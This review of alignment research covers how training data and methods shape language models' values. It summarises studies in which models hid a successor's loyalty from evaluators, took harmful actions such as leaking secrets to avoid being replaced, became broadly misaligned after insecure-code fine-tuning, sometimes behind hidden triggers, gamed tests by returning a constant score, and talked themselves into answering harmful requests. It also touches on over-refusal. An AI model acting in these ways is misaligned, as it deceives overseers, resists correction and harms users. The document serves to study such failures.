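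The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The bad option always offers something useful for many different aims, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

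| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

So pretraining text can supply dispositions as well as knowledge. The ordinary model was presumably trained on at least as much text about human ethics as the filtered one, yet it chose the bad option more often. The difference came from text about AI. When the prompt tells a model that it is an AI assistant, its behavior seems to depend partly on training text about how AI systems act. On this evidence, training a model on abundant text about human values does not ensure that it will apply them when prompted to act as an AI.

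Text can supply bad dispositions too, but in this experiment it did so much less readily than good ones. Documents about bad behaviour raised the rate of bad choices only from the ordinary model's 45% to 51%, and had no effect on the held-back scenarios. A model choosing at random would pick the bad option half the time, so either figure could reflect indifference as easily as bad intentions. The average also doesn't distinguish a model that guesses from one that consistently picks the good option in half the scenarios and the bad one in the rest.

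The drop from 45% to 9% is too large to be explained by guessing, but it is less clear what the model learned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the scenarios in the same format, including the held-out ones, so the documents may have taught the model to recognise the kind of option that a well-behaved AI picks in such stories. That would be useful, but it would not show that the model would choose the same way in a long task with tools, which models this small can't really attempt.

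### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When a prompt also asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, so most of the difference survived post-training. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because that text made bad behaviour easier for post-training to suppress. But when the researchers added documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

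In some settings, post-training made the model trained on the good documents slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly concerned misuse such as toxic or dangerous requests, and the scenarios, which concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The good documents also did not protect against narrow harmful fine-tuning, which can make a model misbehave broadly. Adding them lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

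The documents that produced these good dispositions came to about 5.5 billion tokens, more than 7,000 times the length of LIMA's dataset. Using about 500 million tokens in a final stretch of training, still more than 600 times the length of LIMA's dataset, worked nearly as well. The misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2%, against 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout training. How little text would be enough is still unknown.

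### How fine-tuning chooses among opinions

Post-training can also move a model's expressed opinions very quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, through fine-tuning. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o judged how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The average of these probabilities served as the model's value on that topic, and the change between two points in training, t and t′, was the drift:

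drift = v(t′) − v(t)

The models were fine-tuned on one of two popular datasets, neither designed to teach political opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca is a synthetic set of instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples express support. The models soon shifted toward the stances common in their data. On immigration, the smallest Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral with WildChat, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, its neutrality hardly changed, but its support rose by 15 points.

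The base models could evidently produce either kind of answer, and the fine-tuning data determined which kind they usually gave. This looks more like selecting values than teaching new ones. But GPT-3.5 was known for declining to take sides, so much of what fine-tuning selected may be a style of speaking. A model that has learned to say there are many perspectives on immigration may be no less partisan in what it does.

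The next stage was preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response over another. The researchers report that training on two standard datasets left the models' values nearly unchanged. They plausibly attribute this to the data, in which the better and worse responses usually took the same side and differed in style, and so provided little information about values. Their figures show some exceptions. With one method, support on climate change rose by 27 points, more than the rise in support for immigration that Alpaca had produced.

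To check the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated responses for and against a position to each of 9,453 prompts and trained the models to prefer one side. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points when supportive answers were preferred. When hostile answers were preferred, it moved the model only part of the way toward them, since earlier fine-tuning had made such answers rare. An older method, proximal policy optimization, had almost no effect because it penalises departures from the starting model. They add that later work on Google's Gemini models also found that supervised fine-tuning was the dominant influence on safety behaviour.

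In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, the effects of pretraining survived millions of post-training examples. The content of the examples probably explains the difference. WildChat and Alpaca contained answers on the topics that the researchers tested, while the post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* rarely dealt with an AI deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown. If so, a developer who fine-tunes a model on a thousand polite answers may be leaving the model's conduct in rarer and more serious situations to depend largely on its pretraining text.

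## What small value datasets generalise to

A thousand examples of good behaviour show a model what to do in those situations, but seldom why. Two reasons that support the same action in every example may support opposite actions in a new situation. Experiments since 2025 have found that a small dataset can change a model's behaviour far outside the situations it covers, and that the examples alone often don't determine how it changes.

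### Two profiles that fit the same examples

Suppose a chain of garages fine-tunes a model on 1,000 honest repair quotes. At least two value profiles fit these examples. A model with profile H always quotes honestly, while a model with profile C quotes honestly unless overcharging would be profitable and nobody could find out. Every customer in the dataset could have checked the quote, so H and C agree on all 1,000 examples.

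Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two profiles in the light of the data, D:

P(H | D) / P(C | D) = [P(H) / P(C)] × [P(D | H) / P(D | C)]

The first ratio on the right is the odds before training. The second compares how well each profile predicts the data. Both profiles predict the same quotes, so this ratio is exactly 1 and training doesn't change the odds. If C was twice as likely as H at the start, it is still twice as likely after any number of quotes.

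The formula has no term for how much training is needed. Quick fine-tuning suggests that some profile that fits the examples was easy to reach from the base model, but that profile could be H or C. Real training also doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. In a neural network, the starting odds correspond to how easily training reaches each profile from the pretrained parameters, which is much harder to work out. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns an aim that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere.

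One well-chosen example would distinguish H from C better than a million ordinary ones. Suppose that, with a customer who could never check, H gives an honest quote 99% of the time and C gives one 1% of the time. One honest quote to such a customer then multiplies the odds in favour of H by 99. But these customers may be too rare to turn up in a random sample. Even if the garages deliberately added examples of them, the data would still fit a profile that overcharges only when the sum is larger than any in the examples.

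A thousand solved competition problems rule out far more. Each AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so a faulty method that answers more or less at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting both of two problems right.

### One cheese dataset and two values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) sets up an ambiguity like this on purpose. It uses chat transcripts in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favour affordable things, because they favour American things, or just because they like cream cheese.

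The researchers first trained two copies of a base model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on synthetic documents about a different model spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to a liking for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese transcripts. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

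The cheese transcripts did contribute something, since models that trained on the documents and then on general instructions alone showed the intended value less strongly. But which value the transcripts strengthened depended on the documents. The experiment doesn't show what a model would have learned from the transcripts alone, and a preference for cheap cheese is very different from honesty under pressure.

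The next experiment applied the method to a problem closer to safety, using a spec about self-preservation. The spec explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters trained on documents about the spec, then on short conversations that followed it. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can prevent this by, for example, leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger.

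Rates of harmful action fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this. Models trained only on the conversations still took harmful actions 48% and 14% of the time, even when the conversations included written reasoning about the spec.

This is better evidence of a held value than most tests of polite conversation provide, because the model has to find the opportunity for itself and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. The conversations also looked nothing like the test. But the spec covered the very kind of failure the test measures, so the results don't show how the model would handle a temptation the spec didn't cover.

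With the documents, Qwen2.5 also needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a given rate of good behaviour. But the documents came to 41 million tokens, about 55 times the length of LIMA's whole dataset, so much of the training had moved to an earlier stage. When trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions came close to zero harmful actions, so a harder test might show a difference again.

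Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared three specs built on the same five rules: one with only the rules, one that also explained the reasons for them, and one that added detailed sub-rules. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action at a rate of 20%. Sub-rules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. Both additions also lowered the overall rate of harmful action. Explaining the intended reason for a rule seems to be a fairly efficient way to exclude unwanted readings of it, as one would expect if the examples alone leave several readings open.

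### Bad behaviour from insecure code

Small datasets can also bring out bad dispositions. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

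It also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, claiming that AI should enslave humans, giving harmful or illegal advice and praising Nazi ideology. On a small set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. Some of their models misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

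Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. Those trained to comply did so, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused explicit harmful requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for a security flaw, for example for teaching. Models trained on this data did not show the broad misbehaviour.

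The answers in that control were the same, but they suggested a different kind of person. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who writes a flawed program for a class is being helpful. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as what it writes.

They got a similar effect from lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and fine-tuned other models on the results with the instruction removed. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, so a reader might have guessed the intent. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter experiment. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it generate number sequences, and discarded any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations.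 Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. Reading a dataset is therefore not a reliable way to tell which dispositions training on it will bring out.

The effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training either. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. However, they had to put the questions inside a programming task to get anything other than code, and some answers could be classed equally well as insecure code or as misalignment. Still, this suggests that pretraining had already made the bad disposition available, as it had with the good dispositions that Tice and colleagues drew out of synthetic documents.

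### Why the misbehaviour spreads

A popular explanation involves personas, the characters a model has learned from text to portray. In stories and on forums, people who sabotage a customer's code tend to be unpleasant in other ways, so training on such code might make a malicious character more likely in general. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) review this explanation and two others in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. One is that different harmful datasets all push a model's internal activity in roughly the same direction. The other is that models learn to misbehave everywhere more easily than they learn to misbehave in only one domain.

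Li, Dai and colleagues argue instead that the misbehaviour spreads mostly to prompts that the model already treats as similar to the training data. They tested 12 combinations of a model and a harmful dataset. In each case, they recorded the model's internal activity on the training prompts before fine-tuning and took the average. They then measured how far each of 822 other prompts lay from it:

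distance = 1 − cos(activity on the prompt, average activity on the training prompts)

After fine-tuning, responses to nearby prompts were more harmful than responses to distant ones, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The correlation was almost zero before fine-tuning.

The form of the data also mattered. Rewriting medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content reduced the rate of misalignment by an average of 52.5%. There was also only weak support for a common direction across datasets. In one Olmo model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

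The correlation probably exaggerates how predictable any single response is. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores of prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best result from any layer of the network, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The model that graded harmfulness also agreed only moderately with human graders (correlation of 0.60).

They reject the persona explanation because a prompt that tells a model to be evil affects near and distant prompts alike, whereas fine-tuning does not. This shows that fine-tuning differs from an instruction, but it doesn't rule out personas, because training could make a malicious character more likely in some contexts than in others. Betley and colleagues had already found more misalignment when a question's format resembled that of the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues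 (2026) also found that the effect varied across questions and could be partly predicted from a model's internal activity before the harmful fine-tuning.

On either account, a few thousand harmful examples don't make a model behave badly on every subject. If good dispositions spread the same way, training on a small set of considerate answers would improve behaviour least in situations least like those in the set, which may include the dangerous ones. This remains a guess, because Li, Dai and colleagues tested only harmful or eccentric datasets.

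### Rewarding good behaviour

In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported on whether good behaviour also spreads, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (openness to correction and shutdown). They then had a language model generate difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 domains, from medicine to music, with criteria for a good response to each. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a visit in 50 minutes. A good response avoids updating the whole fleet for the sake of appearance.

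Two copies of a model then went through reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing. One copy trained on the usual data, and the other on the same data with 5% replaced by conversations about the traits. The second copy did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The difference was statistically significant on 30 of the tests where it did better and on three where it did worse.

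In another run, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating on code. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another version, with no health or science conversations in the 5%, improved on health tests. The improvements therefore can't be due only to shared subject matter between the training conversations and the tests.

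The improvement depended on what was rewarded. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests. A LIMA-style dataset contains sample answers but no separate reward, so the result may not carry over to it. And 5% of a large reinforcement learning run on an already capable model could be a lot of data. The study is evidence that good behaviour can generalise broadly, but it doesn't show that a small dataset is enough.

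The trained behaviour was also harder to override with a prompt. Across five health evaluations, telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the ordinary copy's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but the trait-trained copy's only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice affected both copies about equally.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model learned to do so nearly as well as the comparison model, with its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, falling by 0.31 against 0.35. But its score on general questions about alignment fell much less, by 0.07 against 0.46. They acknowledge that this protection may come from long reinforcement learning in general, since the comparison model had not been through the reinforcement learning.

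Some of the gains on the most worrying behaviours look weaker once refusals are excluded. The trait-trained copy refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary copy. Among prompts that neither copy refused, the gains on scheming (0.549 to 0.551) and on deception in the model's written reasoning (0.613 to 0.610) almost disappear. Refusing may sometimes be the right response, but a model that had merely become more cautious would also refuse more often. Most of the other gains survived, including those on all seven trained traits that the researchers tested directly, though the score for avoiding deceptive use of tools reached only 0.122.

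The evidence on cheating in code is also mixed. In a separate analysis of the impossible coding tasks, the two copies misbehaved at nearly the same rate, 49.7% and 47.3%. On the 16 tests that drew on real use of OpenAI's products, which look less like tests to a model, the average gain was 3.6 points. The trait-trained copy still did better on 14 of them, so the improvement isn't confined to artificial tests.

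Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that broad traits underlie many kinds of good behaviour. To check, they compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. If one trait accounted for most of the variation, a model that did well on one test would generally do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, slightly above chance. The strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% in shuffled data. Good behaviour, as these tests measure it, seems to have a common component and many separate ones.

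### Training on one value at a time

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, October 2026) measured the side effects of training on single values. The researchers took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, including giving honest feedback on creative work, not moralising, and respecting a user's chosen approach. For 49 of these values, they found 4,000 pairs of responses in which one response clearly fitted the value better. They trained a separate copy of each of four open models on each value, using direct preference optimization. They repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic examples per value.

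They tested every copy on dilemmas in which two values conflict. In one, a user facing the first frost of the year wants a definite yes or no about pruning roses, when the honest answer may be less definite. If a is the original model's average score for following a value, and a′ is the score after training on some other value, the spillover is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls

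A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives G = 0.5, meaning that training closed half of the remaining gap. A G of −1 means that the model no longer follows the value at all.

For one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on a value moved that value by 0.33 on average and moved the others more than half as much, by 0.18 up or down. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another. In earlier work the researchers cite, training models to be warmer and more empathetic made them more sycophantic and less accurate.

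Even the intended effect was modest. By the same formula, training on LIMO's 800 solutions closed 56% of the gap on the 2024 AIME. The comparison is loose, because a perfect score on the dilemmas isn't the aim. A model that put one value first in every dilemma would not be a good model.

Comparing the written descriptions of two values would hardly help a developer foresee side effects, since the rank correlation between the descriptions' similarity and the measured spillover was 0.05. The best predictions came from the model's internal activity. For each value, the researchers measured how this activity differed between responses that followed the value and responses that went against it. The similarity between these differences correlated with spillover at 0.45, where the best possible score for a method of this kind was 0.89. An earlier write-up of the project, *may research note*, had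 reported 0.32 for nine values.

The side effects were nevertheless fairly consistent. Their patterns had an average correlation of 0.76 across models and training methods, so a developer could learn a lot about one model by running the experiment on another. Some combinations of values are also more robust than others. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message into its conversations that made it appear to have already acted against one of those values. Models were more likely to return to the trained behaviour when the values in their set had similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43.

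These results cover fairly mild values in ordinary chat. They exclude values such as not threatening humanity, because models refused to write the opposing examples. One Qwen model wrote the dilemmas, judged the responses and labelled the preference data, so its interpretation of each value affected every step. The earlier write-up also warns that a model may follow a value in chat but drop it when working as an agent, for example by irreversibly deleting someone's emails without asking first.

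### Shortcuts in skills

One objection is that skills can generalise in the wrong way too. A model may learn a rule that works only on problems like those it trained on, or learn to satisfy the program that marks its work. Jagadeesh and colleagues give an example from the copy that had only the usual reinforcement learning. A user wants to improve a program that detects attacks on people's identity, and the supplied tests require a high accuracy score. The model recommends replacing the evaluation with a function that returns a constant score, which would make the tests pass without improving the program's ability to detect attacks.

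A checkable answer doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended skill. It only rules out methods that fail the check, which eliminates many when the check is close to what people want, as with the answer to a mathematics problem, and few when it isn't. If someone only wants answers, it matters little which method a model uses, as long as the method gives the right answer to every problem. But value profiles that give the right response to every example in a dataset can still differ in ways that matter a great deal.

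Tests on new cases also work better for skills than for values. If a model has learned a shortcut, a problem where the shortcut fails will expose it. LIMO's gains on unfamiliar subjects and in another language are partly evidence of this kind. The garages could test honesty by inventing a customer who seems unable to check the quote, but a model with profile C would quote honestly if it could detect that the customer was a test.

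## What reasoning training does to values already trained in

Developers often train a model to refuse harmful requests either before or after training it to reason. Comparing the two orders shows how well each kind of training survives the other. Nearly all the evidence is about refusals. Research on alignment in reasoning models has mostly examined safety, as *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) points out, so there is much less evidence about honesty or fairness.

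### Refusals after reasoning training

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models that other teams had trained to reason. One was the 7-billion-parameter s1.1, made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles. Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On 313 harmful requests, it gave a harmful answer less than 5% of the time, while s1.1 did so 80.2% of the time. The other reasoning models in the study, which had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, did so 60% to 95% of the time.

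These rates are high partly because the scoring was strict. A judge model graded answers from 1 to 5, and everything above 1 counted as harmful, including a mostly useless answer with one relevant detail. But the same judge graded the starting models' answers, so strict scoring can't explain the increase.

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in larger models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 test questions. That share rose to 60.4% after training on s1.1's examples, and to 29.5% when LIMO's were used instead. Harmful answers were identified with an automated filter that was sensitive to mild offences. The only harmful answer printed in the paper is the translation of a swear word.

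Huang and colleagues also report a rise to 50.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, again measured against Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. That comparison is doubtful because DeepSeek made the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family from a mathematical base model. The larger model may also have started from a base model, and so may never have had the refusals it supposedly lost.

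Reasoning training does not always weaken refusals. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on at least 10,000 harmless solutions with long reasoning. The rate of harmful responses about doubled for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate fell slightly in two separate runs, while scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, rose by six to eight points. The rate also fell for a Gemma model and a Ministral model, but both became worse at competition mathematics, so their reasoning had not really improved. Size alone doesn't explain the 14-billion-parameter result, because Huang and colleagues saw large losses at 32 billion parameters.

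### Reasoning after safety training

Huang and colleagues then trained the reasoning models on safety data, using two sets of 1,000 examples. In the first, which they call DirectRefusal, each harmful question is followed by a short, fixed passage of reasoning and a flat refusal. The second came from an existing dataset, SafeChain, whose answers include long reasoning.

DirectRefusal cut s1.1's harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%. It also lowered the model's average over three reasoning tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that Qwen had scored before any reasoning training. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips. SafeChain lowered the average less, to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

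They named this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it more formally. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards, then

tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ) when this is positive, and zero otherwise.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loss of reasoning ability from safety training as inevitable. That seems too strong, given the results in *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had DeepSeek R1 answer about 41,000 harmful requests after reasoning about a written safety policy. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers kept 1,000 of those with perfect marks, chosen for variety. They trained five models distilled from R1 on these, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average share of safe responses rose by 28 to 55 percentage points. Average reasoning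 scores fell by between 1.1 and 3.0 points for four of the models and rose by 1.3 for the largest.

Both studies used DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distillation. Training on a thousand blunt refusals lowered its GPQA score by 15 points, while training on STAR-1's thousand examples raised it by five. The effect on reasoning therefore depends heavily on the examples. DirectRefusal's examples all have very short working, which presumably teaches the model not to think for long. STAR-1's examples keep the long working, and R1 wrote them, so they resemble text that these models already produce. Huang and colleagues suspected that such a resemblance helps, because this model lost only one point with SafeChain, whose answers came from a related DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues also used five times the learning rate that Wang and colleagues did, which could account for some of the damage. *Mitigating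 Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists other remedies from the literature, such as shortening the working in the safety examples and freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

Reasoning scores also don't measure how much safety training can worsen responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous. Two of the STAR-1 models responded properly to such requests only 68.9% of the time. Adding 915 harmless examples raised this to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 94.0% to 90.3%.

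### The two directions compared

The table shows the main results. Changes within a row mean more than differences between rows, because each study used its own test of harmful responses and Zhu and colleagues used a larger set of GPQA questions than the others. Yong and Bach present their reasoning scores only in a chart.

| Study | Starting model | Further training | Harmful responses (%) | GPQA (%) |
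|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and Bach | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 solutions (s1.1) | under 5 → 80.2 | – |
| Yong and Bach | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The same, plus 50 safety examples | under 5 → 4.9 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 solutions (s1.1) | 16.7 → 60.4 | 40.4 → 58.6 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 solutions (LIMO) | 16.7 → 29.5 | 40.4 → 49.5 |
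| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10,000 solutions | 13.3 → 25.3 | 33.3 → 35.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10,000 solutions | 7.0 → 4.7 | 38.4 → 44.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | 1,000 blunt refusals | 60.4 → 0.8 | 58.6 → 35.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | 1,000 SafeChain examples | 60.4 → 30.8 | 58.6 → 51.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | LIMO (32B) | 1,000 blunt refusals | 29.5 → 1.2 | 49.5 → 34.9 |
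| Huang and colleagues | LIMO (32B) | 1,000 SafeChain examples | 29.5 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 41.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | R1 distillation (32B) | 1,000 blunt refusals | 50.7 → 6.3 | 55.6 → 40.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1 distillation (32B) | 1,000 STAR-1 examples | 31.6 → 3.9 | 56.6 → 61.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | R1 distillation (7B) | 1,000 STAR-1 examples | 54.6 → 6.7 | 46.0 → 41.4 |

Elicited reasoning doesn't look reliably more durable than trained refusals. Fine-tuning s1.1 and LIMO on blunt refusals erased all of their GPQA gains from reasoning training and left each model about five points below its original score.

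The comparison with blunt refusals may be unfair, because they demonstrate the opposite of long working, while worked mathematics solutions demonstrate nothing about harmful requests. SafeChain is a fairer comparison because its examples contain long working. Training on it removed about two-fifths of s1.1's gain on GPQA and nearly nine-tenths of LIMO's, without making LIMO any safer. The GPQA scores are noisy because they come from about 200 questions, but these losses are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a skill persists once it has been elicited.

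The models may have lost the habit of working at length more than their skill in mathematics and science. One could test this by taking a model after safety training and forcing it to keep working, the method Muennighoff and colleagues used on s1. If its scores recovered, the skill would have survived safety training, much as the models' ability to recognise harm survived reasoning training almost intact.

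### Was the refusal training shallow?

One explanation for the weakened refusals is that they were shallow to begin with. Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer was enough to make Llama 2 refuse is consistent with this. Refusals that depend on the first few words of a response could easily fail once a model begins every response with reasoning.

If so, further training on almost any harmless data should weaken refusals. Yong and Bach cite earlier studies that found this in models that don't reason before answering. But a control by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the kind of data matters. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 ordinary step-by-step mathematics solutions, the share of its responses that were harmful rose from 10.0% to 12.7%. With the same number of long reasoning traces, the share rose to 20.3%. The two datasets differ in more than the form of the reasoning,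 so this control is suggestive at best.

After reasoning training, the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but were less likely to act on that distinction. When Yong and Bach asked reasoning models to classify the 313 requests, the models labeled 95–99% of them unsafe. Since every request was harmful, a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. Zhu and colleagues used a better test that included harmless requests. A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could still tell the two kinds apart with 98% accuracy after the reasoning training.

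### A shift towards compliance

Another explanation is that reasoning data teaches a model to comply. Every example pairs a question with an attempt to answer it, and none contains a refusal.

To look for such a shift, Yong and Bach computed the average difference between the starting model's internal activity when it complied with requests and when it refused them. They then measured how far each model's activity lay along this compliance direction at the last token of a harmful request, before the model had written anything. The score was strongly negative for the original Qwen and strongly positive for s1.1. This is good evidence for the explanation, because s1.1 was already inclined to comply before it had written any reasoning.

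Zhu and colleagues' results are messier. In the 7-billion-parameter model, activity on harmful requests moved away from refusal in every layer where safety-related change was concentrated. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the movements in different layers nearly cancelled out, even though its harmful responses had also doubled. Still, in both models, requests whose activity moved further from refusal tended to get more harmful answers, with rank correlations of 0.48 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.28 in the 7-billion-parameter model.

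A shift towards compliance also doesn't explain why LIMO's examples did so much less harm than s1.1's, since LIMO's contain no refusals either. LIMO covers only mathematics, whereas s1.1's questions come from 50 subject areas. If fine-tuning mostly affects prompts that resemble the training data, as Li, Dai and colleagues found with harmful datasets, a broader set would make the model comply with a wider range of prompts. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by varying the range of subjects while keeping the number of examples and the source of the solutions the same.

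### Room to justify an exception

Yong and Bach also noticed that a model would often recognise a request as harmful and then reason its way to helping anyway. It might assume that the request was for research or fiction, though the user had given no sign of this. They call this self-jailbreaking, after the term for tricking a model into breaking its rules. They searched s1.1's training data for phrases typical of such excuses and found none.

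To check whether the excuses made a difference, they had the model rewrite the sentence containing the excuse in 102 cases until the excuse was gone. The original sentences had raised the model's compliance score by 3.1 and lowered its perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the rewritten ones barely changed either. Pushing the model's internal activity back towards perceiving harm after it had made an excuse also produced more refusals. Excuses therefore seem to cause some of the harmful answers, but they can't explain all of them, because only 20% to 60% contained one, depending on the model. The models had only 500 tokens to think, so the effect doesn't require especially long reasoning.

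Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran a cleaner test of reasoning by itself. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without thinking first, so the researchers could switch thinking on and leave the parameters unchanged. The share of unsafe answers rose at all four sizes:

| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
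| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The rise for the largest model could be chance. All four rises are much smaller than the 44-point rise that Huang and colleagues found after training on s1.1's examples, but Alibaba designed Qwen3 to work with or without reasoning, which may have limited the damage. The rises grew to between 5 and 13 points when Latif and colleagues also counted unsafe material in the models' reasoning. That matters for open models, whose users can read the reasoning. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that safety declines steadily as reasoning gets deeper, but part of its evidence is accuracy on altered logic puzzles, which has little to do with restraint.

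Reasoning can also strengthen refusals. Wang and colleagues trained three R1-distilled models on STAR-1's examples, with and without the reasoning. Without it, the models gave safe responses 18.5 percentage points less often on average. Whether a model uses its reasoning to excuse a harmful answer or to recall a safety rule seems to depend on what it practised in training.

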